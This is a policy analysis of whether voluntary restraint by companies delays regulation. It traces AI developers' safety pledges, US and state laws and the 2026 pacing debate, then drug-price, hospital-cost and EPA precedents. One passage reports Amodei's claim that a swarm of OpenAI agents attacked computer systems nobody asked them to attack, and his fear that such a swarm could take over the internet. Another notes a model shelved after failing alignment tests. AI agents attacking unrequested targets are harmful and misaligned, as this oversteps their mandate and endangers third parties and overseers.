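Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats applied only to minors, but frontier AI developers have made broader promises about which models they will release, and sometimes about which they will train. This practice began before there was any serious threat of regulation. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent English, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. By 2023 several legislatures were working on rules for such systems.

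### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included testing models before release with some help from outside experts, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

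The companies gave up very little, and most of their commitments were self-regulation rather than restraint. No company agreed to delay or withhold a model, and the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose it would also have scored zero, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures private. The scores may therefore understate what the companies did.

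The commitments did not delay the first federal rule. The White House had said in July that it was drafting an executive order, and Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any known model had used at the time, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By their own terms, the commitments should have remained in effect after that, since no federal regulation replaced the order.

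### Company policies and the laws that absorbed them

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if a model became dangerous in specified ways before matching safeguards were ready. One such danger was giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies over the next eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

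A promise like this requires nothing of a company until one of its models reaches the limit, and the company sets the limit and decides whether a model has reached it. The developers could also loosen the terms. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar protections.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that such policies were a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it. In 2024 California's lawmakers tried to go further by passing SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported. It requires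 large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

| Law | Adopted | Applies from | What frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | August 2025 for general-purpose models; fines possible from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
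| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties; from 2028, have an independent audit every year |

The company policies probably affected the content of these laws more than their timing. SB 53 mostly required developers to do publicly what the largest ones already did voluntarily, so accepting it required little change from those companies. As in Denicolò's signalling model, lawmakers may have learned from the policies that companies could afford to comply with a rule. The policies may also have given lawmakers a standard to adopt, one less strict than SB 1047's.

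Lobbying is a competing explanation for the mild terms, especially in New York. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After technology companies pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken or veto the bill, she negotiated amendments that cut that maximum to $1 million and brought the text close to California's.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

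In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. According to Time, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

This is the problem of free riding, and Anthropic's solution resembles the one in Han and colleagues' model, where developers willing to pledge protect themselves by not holding back against rivals that refuse to pledge. Unlike the developers in the model, Anthropic had no one to pledge with in February, and there was no penalty for cheating.

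California's law did not prevent the change. A developer has to follow its published framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises might encourage them to promise less, although Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change.

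### Two models held back

Developers have also held back finished models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only a month or two.

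Commercial risk can explain both decisions without reference to any law. A company that sells a model likely to deceive its users or break into other people's systems risks lawsuits and lost customers. No American rule that would have stopped either release was close to passing. The strongest argument for a political motive is timing, since OpenAI's decision became public on 28 September, the day before AI executives met President Trump. But the model had also failed a test, and OpenAI would have had to respond to that whatever the date.

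### The call for a slower pace

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for something broader that they called pacing, which meant slowing progress in AI capabilities without halting it. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

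On 12 September Amodei endorsed the idea, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

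His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not directly slow anything. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He may have meant antitrust law, which also led cigarette makers to go to Congress in 1969 and gave drug companies an excuse for vague promises in 2005.

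His rivals agreed within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. None of these statements involved any actual restraint. Musk had also signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no major developer paused, and he launched xAI that same year. The nearest thing to a sacrifice was Altman's announcement that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

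The companies had a political motive to forestall regulation. Congressional elections were 51 days away. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause by law. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

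But the threat of regulation was weak in the short run. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that the industry's warnings were meeting firm resistance in Washington. At least one company was talking to lawmakers about a bill. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

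David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. Sacks does not favor regulation, but his test matches Denicolò's model, in which a step is convincing only if it costs the firm something.

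### The Accord and the blocked bill

The White House responded with an agreement instead of a bill. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: developers should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

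The Accord created no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding, and it did not require anyone to hold back a model. A problem found by an auditor might lead a company to delay a release, but the company would still make that decision. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

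Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had tried to get a binding rule through the Senate. His bill, described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours for those posing an imminent threat to national security.

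Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Republican Ted Cruz blocked it. The bill did not yet have a number, so Warner almost certainly did not expect it to pass that afternoon. Cruz said it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that a federal standard must also deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that America was in a race with China. He was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with senators from both parties. Roll Call's account of his objections includes nothing about the companies' promises, and the White House had not yet released the text of the Accord.

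House Speaker Mike Johnson is a better example of a politician using a voluntary promise as a reason to wait. Outside the White House, he declined to commit to any legislation and praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its internal and external reviews. He had resisted earlier calls to keep the House in session, so he was already reluctant to legislate before the Accord existed, but the Accord gave him an alternative to offer.

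The signatories and the administration read the document differently. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the matter as settled. Amodei told reporters the document was only "a start". The text can support either reading, because it leaves open that lawmakers might eventually make the four layers binding but sets no date.

The administration has since set deadlines for the voluntary steps. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

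### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

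Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. This is meant to slow the loop in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone.

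Other measures affected existing models. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse-detection filters, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety-related projects. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

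Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this Anthropic would have done anyway. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the pause on later stages of their training, as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to settle the question.

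Amodei presented the measures as first steps towards a law he wants. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. The law would let the government block both a model's release and its use inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly be a floor, leaving states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. By contrast, the bargain cigarette makers got in 1970 included a clause that overrode state law and helped them in court.

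A company trying to forestall regulation would be unlikely to ask for all that, but a company that asks for regulation might still hope to gain from a rule that hurts its rivals more. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and a waiting period, so a law requiring them would burden it less than it would a competitor with neither. Amodei has also proposed principles, which are easier to support than a bill with specific penalties.

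### What six weeks buys

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with a mathematical model of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. The group uses the model to project when AI will reach certain milestones with and without a restriction. It reports the median because the results vary widely with the assumptions. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

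On this estimate, only 5% to 7% of the 42 days becomes a delay in dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn.

A waiting period would have more effect if it stayed in force, because it would apply again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They explain that the delay would be short because research would continue during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered a stricter measure, a 15% cap on the share of computing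 power that developers devote to making AI more capable.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
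| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | The rapid phase of AI improving itself | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These numbers all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they aren't independent evidence for one another. Nobody has observed the whole process the model describes, and the group openly favours a much longer slowdown. Still, the difference between two days and a year is so large that it would remain substantial even if the estimates were quite inaccurate.

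Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Amodei was describing the setback for Anthropic. If its nearest rival is three weeks behind, a six-week halt turns Anthropic's three-week lead into a three-week deficit but delays the first model of that strength by three weeks at most, because the rival builds it instead.

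A common limit would avoid this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed one based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to go beyond a set level until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limit is still only a proposal. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think the idea is good but warn that a developer could game the measure.

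### Restraint beside law

The labels in the last column below rest partly on stated motives, which are weak evidence, and partly on how close a rule was.

| Date | What companies did | What lawmakers were doing | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Biden was preparing an executive order | Interim, though little restraint |
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Promises to pause at set danger levels | The EU was completing its AI Act; SB 1047 was before California's legislature from February 2024 | Interim by stated aim |
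| April 2026 | Limited release of Mythos Preview | No rule on releases was close in the US | Unrelated to law |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Congress was debating AI safety without agreement | Probably unrelated |
| 12 September 2026 | Rival chief executives endorsed pacing | Some Democrats were demanding a law before the elections | Unclear; nothing held back yet |
| 29 September 2026 | The Accord | Cruz blocked Warner's bill | Forestalling as Sacks presented it; interim as Amodei did |
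| November 2026 | Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Democrats had just won control of the next Congress | Interim |

Voluntary promises have not visibly delayed the state laws. California, New York and Illinois all acted after the largest developers had published safety policies, and California's SB 53 was built around such policies. SB 53 came a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated reasons for the veto concerned the bill's design. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and still adopted it after the promises began. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, citing technical standards that were not ready.

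Congress is the only place where restraint could have had much effect. More than three years after the first commitments, the United States has no binding federal law on frontier safety. The president opposes one, a Senate committee chairman wants any federal standard to deal with state laws, and the industry lobbies. Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, has helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws. The president's opposition, the chairman's demand and the lobbying would have been obstacles even if no company had promised anything.

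The Accord was less than ten weeks old on 5 December, so it can't yet have delayed a federal law by more than that. It probably hasn't delayed one at all, because the outgoing Congress was far from agreement. Anthropic's training delay had been public for five days by then.

The threat of legislation becomes more credible in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, although Trump could still veto a bill. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, has called AI regulation a top priority. The Accord's standards are due within the new Congress's first month, so opponents of a bill will be able to say that the industry already has auditors and rules. If companies miss the deadlines or the auditors find serious problems, supporters will have a better argument than they had in September.

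## What experiments and price data show

We cannot observe what Congress would have done in 2026 if AI companies had promised nothing, but survey experiments can make a similar comparison on a small scale. Researchers tell a randomly chosen group of people about a voluntary programme, tell another group nothing, and ask both whether they want a law. Because the groups are assigned at random, the second provides the counterfactual that the historical cases lack. But public support for a law in a survey does not mean that legislators will pass one. Evidence of behaviour under real threats of regulation comes from records of prices, costs and inspections, which have no such comparison group.

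### Many firms doing a little

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested the idea behind the pollution model, that modest voluntary cuts can reduce demand for a stricter law. They ran experiments in the United States on voters, government officials and environmental activists, whom they reached with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group. The questions covered six environmental issues, including a proposed ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks.

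Participants in three groups read about companies that had voluntarily reduced some environmental harm, then said whether they wanted the government to regulate. The experimenters randomly and independently varied how many companies took part and how much they reduced the harm. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, and programmes that only half the industry had joined mostly did not reduce support for a law.

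Breadth therefore mattered more than it does in the pollution model, where only the average cut counts. A likely reason is that a law can both raise the standard and make every company meet it, and the second is needed only if some companies have stayed out. The FTC made much the same argument about the online advertisers' code in 2000. Breadth is also easier to judge, because anyone can understand "every company" but few people know whether a 20% cut in packaging is a lot.

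For an industry that wants to avoid regulation, the cheapest approach is therefore to get every company to promise a little. A company that goes much further than its rivals bears a higher cost and does less to relieve the political pressure. If the result carries over to AI, the White House Accord, in which many companies promised a little, would reduce the demand for a law more than Anthropic's unilateral training delay.

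The experimental effect may not carry over to real politics. Participants learned about the programme moments before answering, and no campaign group told them it was inadequate. Most real voters never hear of an industry's code, so the experiments probably overstate its effect on them. This objection is weaker for activists and officials, who follow such codes as part of their work and who responded in the same direction as the voters.

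### Whether people believe the promise

The Responsible Business Initiative, a proposal put to Swiss voters, would have required companies based in Switzerland to respect human rights and the environment abroad. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports a survey experiment on the issue with a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Telling people about companies' own efforts lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

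This is compatible with the American finding that modest programmes can work, because a small promise can still be believable. For example, a promise to cut packaging by 5% that every supermarket keeps is easier to believe than a promise to eliminate it with no date or auditor.

If credibility matters, exposing a hollow promise should revive demand for a law. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary action by either supermarkets or car importers. The supermarket text described a promise to use at least 12,000 tonnes less plastic packaging by the end of 2020, equal to almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. A third group read the same claims followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing,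 or making their business look greener than it was.

The accusation damaged the companies' image. On a seven-point scale, people who read it rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective than people who read the neutral text. But it barely changed what they wanted the government to do. Their support for laws to drastically cut the use of disposable products or petrol and diesel cars was about the same as in the other groups. Their support for making companies report their progress was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the companies' claims, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

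Kolcava suggests that people may already have had firm views about plastic waste, or may have wanted so much regulation that they could hardly want more. Some also seem to have decided that consumers should solve the problem by buying less plastic. The accusation made people in the supermarket group more likely to hold consumers responsible.

The effects also differed by politics. People on the left and those who cared most about the environment became less supportive of government intervention after reading the companies' claims, and the greenwashing article did not raise their support above that of similar people who had read the neutral text. The claims did not reduce support among people on the right and those less concerned about the environment, and the greenwashing article tended to raise it. These subgroup comparisons are less reliable than the main results because Kolcava could randomise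 what people read but not their politics. If they are right, though, voluntary action most reduces support for a law among the people most likely to organise for one.

One way around the problem is to decide in advance what happens if the promise fails. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) argue in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance* that joint arrangements between industry and government win more public support if they include monitoring and a trigger for government intervention. Such a trigger would also remove the need to win a new political fight each time a company is caught exaggerating.

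The Swiss initiative shows that support in a poll can be much higher than support in a vote. In May 2020, 78% of people polled were in favour or quite in favour, according to Swissinfo's *Strong support for responsible business initiative*. In the referendum that November, only 50.7% voted yes. The initiative also needed a majority in most of Switzerland's 26 cantons but won in only 8, according to *Vote on Responsible Business Initiative* (2020) by economiesuisse, a business federation that had opposed it. A weaker counter-proposal from the government and parliament became law instead in 2022, according to the timeline in *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision* (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, 2022).

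Support therefore fell by about 27 percentage points in six months, during a campaign in which both sides could answer each other. An experiment that shows people one paragraph can't reproduce such a campaign. The popular vote was so close that even a tiny effect of companies' voluntary efforts could have decided it, but the initiative would have failed in the cantons anyway.

### When companies make a law more popular

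Voluntary action can also draw attention to a problem. If a large restaurant chain stops buying eggs from caged hens, some customers will conclude that the problem is being dealt with, but others may learn for the first time that cages are a problem. Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) tested both possibilities in two studies, using practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. It found that company announcements can increase support for a law, although the effect depended on people's politics.

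This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments by Malhotra and his co-authors, because the two teams asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about a law that would make everyone adopt the practice that companies had just adopted, while Malhotra and his co-authors asked about rules much stricter than what the companies had done. A company that gives up cages shows that farming without them is affordable, which is an argument for requiring it of everyone, but a company that uses slightly less plastic doesn't show that anyone could do without plastic altogether. Voluntary action may therefore increase support for a law requiring the same practice while reducing support for stricter rules.

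California's SB 53 fits this pattern because it turned the largest developers' existing practice into law after a stricter bill had failed. But one law can't confirm the explanation, and the two teams also differed in the issues they chose and how they described the companies' actions. Researchers could test the explanation better by asking about both kinds of law after the same announcement in a single experiment.

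### What people want from AI rules

In the largest recent experiment on AI regulation, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied who people think should make the rules. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint design, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. With enough choices, researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Each person compared nine pairs, three each on AI at work, in policing and in warfare.

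| Feature of the proposal | Which version people preferred | Approximate difference in how often they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Its purpose | Safety over innovation | 12 percentage points |
| Who develops it | Governments over technology firms | 3 percentage points |
| Where it applies | Internationally over nationally | 3 percentage points |

People in every country surveyed wanted AI regulation, with average support of 5.3 on a seven-point scale, but they cared much more about its purpose than about who wrote it. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies. People in Brazil slightly preferred companies, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. The combined sample had no clear preference between the two for rules on AI at work. When people rated proposals one at a time, even those developed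 by technology firms scored above the midpoint on average.

These results suggest that many people would accept industry rules that seemed to make AI safer. They don't show what happens to support for a law after companies adopt such rules. In the survey, the "technology firms" option meant that companies would develop the regulation, not that they would hold back a model. The survey predates the incidents and warnings of 2026. Opinions may have changed since, because Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier put more weight on safety.

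No survey experiment appears to have directly tested whether AI companies' restraint changes public support for regulation. Researchers would need to tell some people that one developer had delayed a model, tell others that all the leading developers had done so, and compare how much each group wanted a binding law. They would also need a third group that read only about the risks, because news of a delay might increase support for a law simply by frightening people, as the biologists' letter did in 1974.

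### Drug prices under the Clinton plan

Bill Clinton promised health care reform in his 1992 campaign, and in early 1993 a task force led by Hillary Clinton began to draft a plan. Leaks that spring suggested the plan would control drug prices. Ellison and Mullin (2001) estimate in *Gradual Incorporation of Information* that drug companies' shares lost 52.3% relative to the market between January 1992 and October 1993, and they link the fall to the reform.

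The companies responded by promising to limit their price rises. Merck, one of the largest, had been the first to do so, pledging in 1990 to keep its rises at or below inflation. No other major company followed at the time. Ellison and Wolfram report that nine companies had made such a pledge by March 1993, and that a later government document identified twelve more that did so that year.

The industry's trade body, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, wanted something stronger than separate promises, so in March 1993 it asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce a common limit without breaking antitrust law. It argued that a formal agreement would allow independent audits and action against companies that broke their word. This was a sensible answer to free riding in an industry where more than 20 companies together made only three-quarters of sales. The association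 said it would end the scheme if Clinton's plan became law, but did not say what would happen if the plan failed. The department refused the request on 1 October.

Companies seem to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram examined the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs, counting each strength and package size separately. Most prices did not change between April and October 1993, while the department was considering the request. Of the 162 that did, 82 rose by between 4.15% and 4.25%. No more than one or two prices had risen by that amount in any earlier half-year.

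The choice of 4.2% is odd because the companies had promised to hold price increases to general inflation, which had not been above 4% since July 1991. The only relevant figure Ellison and Wolfram could find was the 1992 rise in drug makers' own prices, which the association's president had quoted in a speech. The companies may have limited themselves to the industry's previous rate of increase rather than the lower general rate they had promised.

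What buyers actually paid is less clear, since hospitals and pharmacies negotiate discounts from list prices. Ellison and Wolfram could examine discounted prices only for antibiotics, where they found some bunching of price changes in 1993, but nothing as striking as in list prices. The average antibiotic price rose by 0.1% in the six months to October 1993, after rising by 0.3% in the previous six months and falling by 0.5% in the six months before that. If antibiotics were typical, the companies restrained list prices, which politicians could see, more than the prices customers paid. Real attempts at restraint may also have been lost among thousands of separate negotiations.

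To separate politics from other causes, Ellison and Wolfram compared companies that had more or less to fear from regulation. One measure was the share of sales from drugs used mainly by the elderly, whose prices the government could most easily control through Medicare, its insurance programme for older people. In 1993, companies with a larger share were more likely to raise prices by exactly 4.2%. The relationship was reversed in 1992, so a permanent difference between the companies is a less likely explanation. But the 1993 result is only weakly statistically significant, and all the drugs came from 23 companies.

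Their other measure, the number of years left on a company's patents, did not predict which companies coordinated. It was closely related to how fast a company's political donations had grown, which suggests that some companies donated instead of making pledges. An earlier version of the study, *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, found that companies with longer patents and growing donations slowed their price rises more than competitors in 1992 and 1994. That would mean they donated as well as restraining prices. Either way, counting only the pledges would miss part of the industry's effort to influence the law.

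Drug price growth slowed from three times the rate of inflation to almost exactly the rate of inflation by 1993, according to The Incidental Economist, a health policy site. Ellison and Wolfram acknowledge that other changes in the market may have contributed to the slowdown.

Congress never passed the law that the drug industry feared. Clinton's September 1993 plan left out general price controls on drugs, though it would have let Medicare refuse to pay for new drugs that cost too much. Congress abandoned the reform a year later, after opposition from businesses and consumer groups, and Medicare gained the power to negotiate drug prices only in 2022. The price pledges can't explain much of that 29-year delay. Ellison and Wolfram say the reform failed for too many reasons to show whether companies can keep an issue from coming to a vote.

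The evidence is much better on why companies restrain themselves than on whether restraint buys time. It shows an industry measurably changing its behaviour while a serious threat of regulation lasted. Stango's study of credit card companies found that larger issuers were more likely to cut interest rates after politicians threatened to cap them. When one issuer announced a cut, its competitors' share prices rose too, apparently because investors thought that one company's restraint protected the whole industry.

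Even so, the drug companies' promise to restrain prices was easier to make than a promise by AI developers to delay launches would be. A company can hold a price down for a year and raise it again once the threat of regulation passes, but a developer that releases a dangerous AI model may have no way to take it back, especially if anyone can copy it. A price pledge also costs every company something at once, while a company that delays a product may permanently lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

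### The hospitals' Voluntary Effort

American hospitals had made a similar promise in the late 1970s, and Congress's response to it is better documented. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter proposed to limit the growth of hospitals' revenue to about 9% a year, when their costs were rising by more than 15%. Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House subcommittee handling the bill, challenged hospitals to control costs themselves. That December the American Hospital Association, the American Medical Association and the trade body for for-profit hospitals launched the Voluntary Effort, promising to cut cost growth by two percentage points in each of the next two years.

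| Year | Target for growth in hospital costs | Actual growth | Rise in consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | None | 15.6% | 6.5% |
| 1978 | 13.6% | 12.8% | 7.6% |
| 1979 | 11.6% | 13.4% | 11.3% |
| 1980 | No target in the original pledge | About 17% | 13.5% |
| 1981 | No target in the original pledge | About 18% | 10.3% |

The hospitals beat their first target easily, and opponents of Carter's bill used this to argue against it. In July 1978 a House committee voted 22 to 21 to remove the compulsory limits and endorse the voluntary programme. The Senate passed a milder bill that October, but the House did not vote on it. In 1979 Carter proposed a new version that would impose compulsory limits only if hospitals failed to meet a voluntary target. On 15 November the House voted 234 to 166 to replace it with a bill to encourage voluntary efforts and set up a commission to study the problem.

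Lawmakers wrote support for the Voluntary Effort into the text that replaced the proposed law. The committee margin in 1978 was one vote, so the programme could well have decided the result. It is a less convincing explanation for the much larger defeat in 1979, when costs were already growing faster than the hospitals had promised. Hospitals and doctors had also lobbied hard throughout and contributed to many members' campaigns, and Congress was generally losing patience with Carter's proposals.

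Growth then rose well above its 1977 level, which looks like an industry relaxing once the threat had gone, though general inflation complicates this interpretation. Relative to consumer prices, hospital costs grew more slowly in 1979, when hospitals missed their target, than in 1978, when they met it. Growth stayed fairly close to inflation in 1980 and far exceeded it only in 1981. The fall in 1978 may not have been entirely voluntary, because several states, including New York and Maryland, had their own compulsory controls.

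In 1982 Congress limited what Medicare paid hospitals for each case, and the following year it replaced cost reimbursement with prices fixed in advance. If one of Carter's bills would otherwise have passed in 1978 or 1979, the delay was three to five years. The later laws covered only Medicare patients, while Carter also wanted to limit payments from private insurers.

The episode also shows that a trigger for government intervention can fail because Congress must first enact it. Carter's second bill contained a trigger, and hospitals were about to miss their own original target, but lawmakers who preferred to wait could vote the trigger down just as they had voted down direct limits.

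### Fewer inspections for volunteers

An agency can reward restraint without a vote by leaving volunteers alone. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited American companies to join 33/50, a voluntary programme to cut their combined releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. A company that missed its goal faced no penalty. About 1,300 companies joined, a minority of those invited.

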